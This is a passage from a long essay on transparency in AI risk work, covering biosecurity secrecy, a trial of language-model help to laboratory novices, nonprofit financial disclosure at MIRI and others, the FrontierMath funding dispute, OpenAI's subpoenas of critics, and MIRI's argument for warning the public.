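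Several readers found fault with the criticism too, pointing out in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to release. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction between present and future models deserved more attention, but thought the policy paper blurred it by recommending action soon. The distinction limits what outsiders can check, because a test of today's models cannot refute a claim about models that nobody has built. People who make such a claim can still say what result, on which future model, would change their minds.

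An employee of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, said the published case looked so thin because biosecurity researchers commonly have evidence that they think would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic route by which a non-expert could cause harm. Their views therefore rest partly on evidence they can't share. The employee admitted that this makes the subject very difficult, because if a researcher has misunderstood a secret example, outsiders have no chance to point out the mistake. A biologist who had taken part in a forecasting group on these risks also thought there were very good reasons not to publish the detailed cases.

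1a3orn largely agreed, but thought an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. It should make a clear argument, say what would count against that argument, and pay trusted opponents to investigate jointly with it. This standard is demanding, but an organisation can meet most of it without compromising security. A researcher can describe an experiment's design, include a control group and name a result that would be reassuring, all without revealing how to make anything.

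The calculation about silent research groups also applies to warnings. Anthropic's warning in 2023 was informative only to the extent that Anthropic would have said something different if its experts had found nothing alarming. Outsiders could not judge that from one statement, particularly as Anthropic sells access to models it controls and might benefit from restrictions on models that anyone can download. They could judge it better once they had seen the company report a reassuring result.

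### An open test

Hardly anyone had measured whether the models helped people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did so on a much larger scale than earlier public studies. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled the making of a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant was in.

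The main outcome was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. The researchers made assumptions about this share when they planned the trial, and subject experts and people with good forecasting records predicted it in a separate survey.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
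| Forecast in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate, but the group with models did very slightly worse. Only nine people finished, five without models and four with them. Hong and colleagues estimated that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

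Other measures favoured the models. The group that had them did better on four of the five tasks. On the task where models seemed to help most, 69% succeeded with them and 55% without. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with models than without. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect looks unlikely.

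In the trial, Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of completing one project from beginning to end. A real attempt would be harder in these respects, but it might be easier in others because an attacker could have more training, more time or newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

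The trial is an example of how research on a dangerous subject can be epistemically transparent. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not quietly choose the most striking comparison afterwards. They also published their analysis code. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it. The trial was not fully independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, helped fund it and had a representative on the board, and company staff helped with the design. But a reader who distrusts the companies can still examine the method and the statistics, which nobody could do with Anthropic's 2023 statement.

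Openness also allowed other researchers to dispute why the models had not helped more. Many people took the result to mean that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished, so most of the others seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to try something that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

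The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect future trials to find a larger effect, which is plausible, but their figures cover only people who had access to models, so they don't change the comparison between the two groups. A new trial would have to show that better advice leads to more success in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which deserves some weight but is harder for a reader to check than a trial.

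Models make a much larger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. People who had seen only this study would probably have expected a much more alarming result from the laboratory.

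### What the companies have reported since

Anthropic has since published some of the comparisons that were missing in 2023. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that in 2024 Anthropic gave some participants a version of Claude to help with basic laboratory procedures and others only the internet, and found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. An attacker would also need materials, practical skill and persistence to turn a plan into a weapon. But Anthropic decided that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education, and it introduced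 stricter safeguards.

The reassuring result from 2024 makes the later one more credible, because it shows that Anthropic will report a test that doesn't support its own warnings. Anthropic also reports that within a year Claude went from below leading experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, not Anthropic, designed that test, but it still measures knowledge, and the laboratory trial showed that knowledge can be far from enough to succeed.

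The safeguards have become much stricter as the models have improved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because people with harmful aims can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Turning away legitimate biologists hurts a company, so Anthropic's willingness to do it is some evidence that it believes its own warning, though weaker evidence that the warning is right.

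Withheld evidence became a problem again in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted over the previous eight months. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the 154-page document included five cases of biological research that could help someone develop a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic did not name the researchers or institutions involved. There are fair reasons not to name them, since some may have been doing legitimate work and a public accusation could ruin them. But without the names, outsiders cannot tell how many of the five cases were dangerous.

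Anthropic said it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate, so some people outside the company may be able to check its claims. It also works with government institutes in the United States and Britain that assess the risks of its models. This is better than asking everyone to trust the company, provided the officials are free to disagree with it publicly. Outside specialists don't all share the company's level of concern. According to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on an analysis in The New York Times, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thought today's chatbots had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, but that this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology.

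### Secrecy among biosecurity researchers

Secrecy can also keep information from the people who are supposed to solve the problem. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, funds much of the work on catastrophic pandemics. One member complained that caution about hazardous information had damaged the movement's thinking on biosecurity. Senior professionals disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, so newcomers had no clear rule to follow, and seniors could not always explain why a topic was off limits without discussing it. Many newcomers deferred to them and concentrated on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, leaving other defences unexplored.

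Deference also made it hard to compare priorities. To judge whether engineered pandemics deserve more money than AI safety, people need to estimate how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone. That means thinking through how it might happen, which the movement discouraged people from discussing. AI alignment research, by contrast, had a lively public debate online.

The complaint's example was stockpiles of protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage, and would last around five years. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but a government would pay only if it believed in a threat far worse than ordinary pandemics, which the advocates could not fully describe. One adviser to the author said this made outsiders suspicious and had already caused a backlash. A sympathetic professor could not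 understand how people expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

Someone who had spent much of their career around secrets made a similar objection to secrecy about AI risk. People rarely change what they are doing without a clear and detailed explanation, and an organisation cannot always know in advance who needs one. Large institutions are also better than small communities at both keeping and uncovering secrets, so a small community that tries to hide its ideas may slow down its allies more than its opponents.

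Researchers can still have good reason to keep some findings secret. The SecureBio employee's example, a realistic way for a non-expert to cause a pandemic, is one of the clearest cases for secrecy. Publishing it would help the public judge the warning, but it could also give an attacker what they needed. The person who made the complaint did not propose releasing such details. They suggested a manual on what is hazardous, a trusted person whom newcomers could text with questions, and a secure forum where vetted researchers could argue freely.

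A grantmaker who ran a biosecurity programme agreed that the problem was real, but thought hazardous information was only one cause of the field's secrecy. Grantmakers also kept quiet because writing things up took time and because they worried about public relations and their relations with future donors. The grantmaker expected these obstacles to be easier to remove, and wanted more open discussion of fairly safe subjects, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons. Someone would still have to decide which subjects were safe, and the grantmaker admitted that even this could be hazardous to discuss.

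## Budgets, donors and conflicts of interest

Donors who can't read an organisation's research can still look at its accounts. Financial transparency means publishing income, donors, spending, reserves and conflicts of interest. It helps outsiders find out whether the organisation spent its money as it said it would, how long it can keep going, and who might be able to influence it. It helps much less in judging the quality of the work.

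### What American law already requires

Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, every year and give a copy to anyone who asks. A charity reports its income, assets and debts on the form, and breaks down its spending into programmes, management and fundraising. It lists what it pays its directors, officers and best-paid staff, and discloses certain business dealings with insiders. It must also state whether it has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and whether it discovered a significant theft or misuse of its assets that year. Very small charities can file a shorter version.

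Public charities must report their large donors to the IRS, but they may remove the names from the copies they give the public, and usually do. An outsider can sometimes identify a donor from the donor's own filings, because private foundations have to list the grants they make. This doesn't work for gifts through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, because the fund reports the grant but not who recommended it.

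The form also contains little about results. A charity describes its three largest programmes in its own words and gives the cost of each, but nobody checks whether the programmes achieved anything. The information is old by the time it appears. A charity whose financial year ended in December 2025 could wait until November 2026 to file if it asked for an extension. Projects run inside a larger charity don't file their own forms, and neither do AI companies' safety teams.

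### Whether a budget can be an information hazard

A closed research group can show donors how much its secret work costs by putting all of it on one line of the budget. A budget could be an information hazard if it named or described individual projects. If the group reported that it had moved most of its money into one named project, other developers would learn which approach it thought promising. Knowing that a nonprofit spent $2 million on salaries would not help them build a more powerful AI system.

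MIRI has more reason than most organisations to cite information hazards as grounds for secrecy, but it doesn't seem to rely on that argument. When a reader of its 2025 fundraising appeal suggested that fear of such hazards had kept its outputs and budget private, an employee replied that the fear explained the closed research but not the lack of complete lists. The employee said MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things without justifying each one. The reader had already suggested a compromise, in which MIRI would give only the general type of any project too dangerous to describe, the hours spent on it and whether it was still running.

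Organisations have other reasons for financial privacy besides containing dangerous ideas. Donors may face harassment if they are named. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Data Subpoenas and Online Harassment Are Silencing Many Nonprofits* describes American nonprofits trying to protect their staff and clients from online abuse, cyberattacks and government demands for confidential records. People also speak less frankly if they expect strangers to read what they say. In an early discussion of transparency at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, one commenter supported publishing its finances and strategy but worried that other disclosures would discourage frank discussion of possible partners and recruits. Another opposed publishing the board minutes for the same reason, and because explaining each decision would take the institute a lot of time.

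These reasons justify withholding different things. Protecting donors' safety can justify withholding their names, but not the size of their gifts. An organisation can also be justified in keeping minutes private so that people speak frankly in meetings, but this doesn't justify hiding its balance sheet. If it calls all these reasons information hazards, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether it is withholding too much.

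### The Singularity Institute and its critics

Donors were asking the institute for better accounts long before it closed its research. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator that recommends only organisations with strong public evidence, wrote that AI's enormous risks deserved serious discussion, but it did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

That August, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the institute was neither transparent nor accountable. The critic thought that even altruistic people respond to incentives, so an organisation that nobody can check tends to drift towards what suits its staff. The critic therefore wanted donors to assume the worst about charities that don't explain themselves, a rule taken from a guest post that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written for GiveWell. The critic advised donors to put their money in a donor-advised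 fund until a more accountable organisation appeared, and urged the institute to publish a page of its mistakes, as GiveWell did.

Somebody at the institute replied that assuming the worst was irrational, since people should act on what is likely, and predicted that no amount of disclosure would satisfy a determined critic. The first point is correct. But an organisation can publish its accounts quickly and at little risk, whereas a research paper may take months, so a well-run group has fewer innocent reasons to withhold them. Missing accounts should therefore worry a donor more than missing papers. In 2014 the critic added a note saying the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

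Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-founder, published a much longer critique. Most of it disputed the institute's arguments about AI, but he also doubted that the institute was competent. He saw no clear goals by which it had agreed to be measured, and thought it had passed up chances to test itself, such as producing useful innovations that outsiders could recognise. He thought such tests mattered especially for a nonprofit, which has no customers to tell it when it is failing. He suggested that withholding money might do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

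Karnofsky was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, equivalent to 22% of the institute's $541,080 budget for that year. He thought the theft represented a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had found no satisfactory public statement of what had happened.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and agreed with much of it, especially the complaints about past competence. In the comments on the published critique, he described recent reforms, such as merging the institute's bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. He thought much of the solution had been to read what experts advised and follow it. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

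Muehlhauser (2012) answered the criticisms at length in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. A reader's friend who was studying accounting said he would never give to a charity without an independent audit. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the institute's Form 990, but said the institute needed a bookkeeper to put its records in order before anyone could audit them. He invited worried donors to earmark gifts for an audit. The offer was practical, but it asked them to pay for the evidence they wanted to see before giving.

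One commenter in the discussion knew of a charity that had lost more to theft than the institute had and told nobody, because donors would have punished it for the theft and given it no credit for honesty. The institute's board had discussed the same risk but reported its loss anyway. The board didn't want a secret that someone could later expose, and it thought it owed donors the truth. It had also learned that embezzlers often steal from several nonprofits before one of the victims goes to the authorities.

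Donors who treat every admitted mistake as a reason to leave will end up supporting the organisations that admit the fewest. They can avoid this by asking how the problem was discovered and what changed afterwards. The institute's reforms were good evidence that it could respond to criticism, but they didn't address Karnofsky's complaint about measurable goals, because a charity can keep its money safe and still spend it on the wrong project.

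In reply to Muehlhauser, Karnofsky added that an organisation with a broad mission should have to meet a higher standard. Donors can compare a group that promises one specific piece of research with others doing similar work, and see whether it delivers. If a group instead promises to do whatever will reduce the danger from AI, donors have to rely much more on their opinion of its staff.

### Why Open Philanthropy decided to share less

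Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, where he defended a less demanding standard. Open Philanthropy published detailed explanations of most of its grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy still wanted outsiders to understand its general thinking and major choices, but no longer wanted to publish the reasoning behind every decision.

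He had spent more than 70 hours writing two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding, and colleagues had also spent time on them. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because the full case depended on many long conversations with experts. General readers couldn't see the whole argument, so they sent few useful criticisms. Open Philanthropy got most of its good criticism from specialists, whom it could consult privately.

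Openness could also damage a policy campaign, because opponents could use a detailed grant report to anticipate its next moves. Karnofsky thought that in rare cases even the date, amount and recipient of a grant could reveal too much, and said that Open Philanthropy would generally delay publishing these details until it had worked out how to explain the grant. This comes closest to showing that a financial record can be hazardous, but the danger was to the campaign and would usually pass when it ended.

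Karnofsky's 2016 position is compatible with his 2012 criticisms. GiveWell has to show its reasoning because it asks the public to follow its recommendations. But Open Philanthropy mostly gave away the money of a few wealthy donors who could question its staff directly. By this standard, an organisation that asks the public for money, as MIRI does, owes more explanation than a private funder.

But private funders' decisions also affect small donors, who often wonder whether an organisation is asking them for money because the large funders have examined it and said no. Someone who later tried to compare AI safety charities for small donors found this hard to tell, because the large funders explained so few of their decisions. The director of one organisation that Open Philanthropy had turned down said he did not know what criteria it used. Open Philanthropy saved staff time by writing less,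 but other people then had to repeat some of its investigations or guess at the results.

### MIRI's accounts

MIRI now publishes more about its finances than the law requires, and sooner. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, in line with its annual spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2024. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million.

| Category | Staff | Other costs | Total |
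|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

The figures don't add up exactly because MIRI rounded them. "Research" mostly means work on governance, such as drafting an international agreement, and MIRI said it still supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. A donor who remembered MIRI's earlier mathematical work and looked only at the table could easily think the $2.3 million was paying for more of it.

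The runway is the time an organisation could keep going without new income:

runway = reserves ÷ annual spending = $10M ÷ $8M = 1.25 years, or 15 months

MIRI wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so in December 2025 it began its first fundraiser in six years to raise the missing $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, $1.8 million of it from individual donors and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching grant. MIRI then received the $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and the $2.9 million from the anonymous donor. The next table shows how much the answer depends on MIRI's spending, assuming it had not yet used any of the reserve.

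| Reserves | Spending $7.1M a year | Spending $8M | Spending $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M, before the fundraiser | 17 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| $13.4M, after the fundraiser | 23 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| $26.3M, after the two large gifts | 44 months | 39 months | 32 months |

MIRI said the donations had roughly tripled its reserves but, going by these figures, the reserves grew to about 2.6 times their previous size. Perhaps MIRI rounded up, or had less in reserve than it expected when the gifts arrived. Either way, a prospective donor in 2026 could see that MIRI no longer urgently needed the money to survive, and would have to ask what it could do with more.

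The accounts also show that MIRI depends on a few donors. About 350 donors gave to the fundraiser, but Moskovitz alone provided 61% of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the fundraiser and the two later gifts. The anonymous donor provided 18%, individual donors to the fundraiser 11% and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 10%.

Because MIRI named Moskovitz, outsiders can look for conflicts of interest. He was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. MIRI wants governments to stop Anthropic and its rivals from building superintelligence, so its largest named donors have been paying for a campaign that could reduce the value of such investments. They are therefore less likely to be using MIRI to protect their holdings, though a large donor could still influence MIRI in smaller ways, such as by making it reluctant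 to criticise one company. Outsiders can't examine the anonymous donor's interests. MIRI could have disclosed more without naming the donor, such as whether the donor had a stake in an AI company.

MIRI also disclosed that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in, and that MIRI expected no net income from it. This is good evidence against the suspicion that MIRI was frightening people to make money from sales, but weaker evidence against the broader worry that alarming books attract donations.

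None of this helps a donor decide whether MIRI's earlier projects succeeded. The reader who had asked about the budget also wanted to know which projects had gone well, how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable risks, and what this record suggested about its ability to carry out new projects. The employee, giving a personal opinion, counted MIRI's early mathematical research and the book as clear successes, and thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought MIRI was good at estimating a project's chance of success, but said that past projects offered few lessons because the new ones would be so different.

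The employee defended MIRI by saying that it suits donors who are happy to pay for varied experiments, most of which will fail, and that people who want measurable results should give elsewhere. This is honest, and funding only work whose benefits are easy to count would be a mistake. But the reader pointed out that other organisations change direction just as often and still answer such questions for their funders. MIRI could also publish its estimates of each project's chance of success alongside the outcome, describing the projects only in general terms. If projects given a 20% chance succeed about a fifth of the time, donors have a reason to trust MIRI's next estimate without anyone having to reveal a dangerous idea.

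### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Some of the mathematicians who helped Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did not know who was paying for their work. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems with unpublished answers. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the test. Epoch revised its paper at the same time to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

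OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. When people complained in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

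No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken this promise. But readers had taken the score as an independent measurement, even though the company being tested had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Some contributors might have declined to help if they had known. Form 990 would not have revealed any of this, since nonprofits don't have to name their customers on it.

Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. It also withheld 20 of the 50 problems in its next and hardest set, Tier 4. These reserved problems are more useful than an apology, because a model that had memorised the others would do noticeably worse on them. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The result shows why people wanted an independent test, though it doesn't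 prove OpenAI's figure was wrong, since OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch had used a newer set of problems.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Later in 2025, OpenAI demanded to know who was funding its critics. It was in a legal battle with Elon Musk, one of its founders, and suspected that he or other competitors were backing some of the nonprofits that opposed it. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

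One was Encode, an AI safety nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI systems. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and, separately, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report that OpenAI wanted documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed.

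Tyler Johnston received a similar demand. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes him as the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a long report on OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI asked for all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaign groups. Johnston said he would happily have replied "man I wish" if the company had asked only whether Musk was funding him.

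Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He called them routine, said companies often use sheriff's deputies to deliver such documents, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The Decoder reports that the recipients saw the subpoenas as deliberate intimidation.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments in the case. A court should know if one side has secretly paid for support. But answering a question about Musk's money doesn't require every message that a one-person nonprofit has exchanged with lawmakers or the press. The breadth of the requests supports the critics' account better than OpenAI's, although it doesn't prove what OpenAI intended, because lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get.

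The subpoenas did damage, whatever their motive. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston says that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about its subpoena. A large company can pay lawyers to deal with such problems, but a very small nonprofit may have to close.

Keeping donors' names private would not have protected these groups much, since a court can order an organisation to hand over unpublished records. A public list of large donors might have answered the narrow question about Musk before anybody asked it, but it would also have shown every other opponent whom to put under pressure. A group could instead state publicly that it takes no money from AI companies or their owners, and let an outside accountant check its records. That would answer the question about competitors without exposing ordinary donors.

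### Paying for the political argument

OpenAI's nonprofit has raised similar suspicions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. It isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. A safety group that accepted the foundation's money would have to persuade outsiders that it could still criticise OpenAI.

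AI companies and their investors also fund political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Critics of Leading the Future say the industry is trying to buy its way out of regulation. Before Anthropic's donation, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that would suit it.

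Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors' names to the US Federal Election Commission. Public First Action is a nonprofit that can campaign on political issues and generally doesn't have to name its donors, even to the IRS. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, can also keep its donors private, so either side can run advertisements about AI without telling viewers who paid for them.

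## The arguments for and against warning the public

MIRI largely stayed out of the public argument about AI until 2023. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI changed course because its own research had failed, it had little hope that anyone else would solve alignment in time, and it had found the public and officials more receptive than it expected. When Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI in 2023, he asked the guests for their p(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, while senators took notes. Bourgon thought the new plan was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

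MIRI set out the details that May in a communications strategy. It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It would address policymakers, the advisers they listen to (especially those with experience in national security) and the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. It also wanted to keep arguing with technical readers, because they would hold it to a high standard. It left other groups to hold protests and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities, and hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team had only two people at the start of 2024. It had about seven by the end of 2025.

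### The argument in four steps

MIRI's case for warning the public can be put as four premises:

1. Alignment research will not be ready before somebody builds superintelligence.
2. Only governments, acting together, can stop companies from building it too soon.
3. Governments will act strongly enough only if officials understand the danger, and public concern makes this more likely.
4. Frank warnings can create that understanding and concern.

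MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. An OpenAI employee argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody can know whether alignment is harder than building powerful AI, since great scientists have often called a problem hopeless a few years before somebody solved it. Another forum user replied that one of the two possible mistakes would be far worse than the other. If alignment research finishes early, nothing is lost, but if superintelligence comes first, there may be no second chance. On this view, not knowing which is harder is a reason to slow down.

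Part of the second premise is easy to accept, since a company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue. Showing that governments could do better is harder. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, objected to a temporary pause that many researchers called for in 2023. He argued that chips would keep improving during the pause, so many more people could build powerful systems when it ended. The race would then involve strangers instead of a few leaders who know each other. This is a good argument against a short pause that doesn't restrict chips, but MIRI wants an indefinite halt that also controls chips. Yudkowsky refused to sign the call for a pause because he thought it asked for too little.

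Until about 2023, MIRI thought an international halt would be so difficult that it put more hope in alignment research. It has since looked for signs that rivals would cooperate. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of engaging on global AI governance. These show that China may be willing to talk, but agreeing to a halt would be a much bigger step.

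The third premise comes from MIRI's view of how laws get made. Politicians build coalitions by compromising, and MIRI fears that compromise would weaken a strong law until it was useless. It therefore thinks that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" policymakers understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. The "only if" is too strong, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear reactors without believing that the next one will probably melt down, and a minister who put the risk from superintelligence at 10% would have a powerful reason to support a treaty.

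To support the fourth premise, MIRI argues that many people who worried about AI had kept quiet or talked only to insiders. If each of them took the others' silence as a sign that the worry was not respectable, a few frank statements could encourage many more. In MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a staff member admitted underestimating how many people would publicly endorse a book with such a blunt title. The endorsements are better evidence that frankness reveals existing concern than that it creates more.

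### What a reader who doubts extinction can accept

MIRI states each premise in a strong form, but weaker forms would also support some kind of public warning.

| Subject | MIRI's version | A weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | It will almost certainly be too late | It might well be too late |
| Governments | Nothing else can stop the race | Companies are unlikely to stop by themselves |
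| Officials | They must understand that everyone would die | They must think the risk large enough to act on |
| Warnings | Only the full, blunt message will work | Informed people should tell the public what they believe |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 90% would expect the campaign to lower it by 0.9 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 5% would expect a reduction of 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000. With eight billion people alive, even the smaller reduction is equivalent to saving four million lives on average. A person can therefore think MIRI far too pessimistic and still think it should warn people, provided that the campaign does not do enough harm to outweigh this benefit.

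The halt that MIRI asks for is harder to justify if the risk is 5%, because it would also delay any benefits AI might bring. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who replied when MIRI published its communications strategy, put the chance of doom this century below 20%. He expected AI to be very good for people now alive, so he was much more reluctant to shut it down. MIRI agrees that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, but it wants people to wait until they know how to do it safely. Barnett and MIRI therefore disagree about how much harm waiting would do, as well as about the risk.

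MIRI also makes a smaller request that people with moderate fears could support. It wants governments and companies to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical controls to halt dangerous AI projects if they later decide to. Building an off switch requires giving up much less than a halt does, and it is useful to anyone who thinks they might change their mind. But a campaign that won only an off switch would fall short of what MIRI thinks is necessary.

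### Whether outreach divides people

Larks, who reviewed AI safety charities in 2018, judged that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation". Larks thought that civil servants usually consult outside experts when making technical policy, so no useful policy would pass without a consensus among leading AI researchers, which a public campaign would make harder to reach. Researchers might dismiss the campaign as ignorant, like opposition to genetically modified food, and the subject could split people into hostile camps, as climate change has. Researchers who came to see safety rules as a burden imposed by outsiders would also be less willing to take extra care voluntarily.

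Larks could think of only one field, nuclear power, in which scientists were fairly content with very strict safety rules. Many of the people who first raised concerns there were scientists themselves. AI has since become more like nuclear power in this respect. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of AI's most cited researchers, have warned of extinction, and so have the heads of leading companies. A campaign can now quote experts instead of attacking them, which weakens Larks's objection considerably. But experts still disagree about how large the danger is. MIRI does not expect to convince most of them and does not think it needs to, so it could still provoke the hostility Larks feared.

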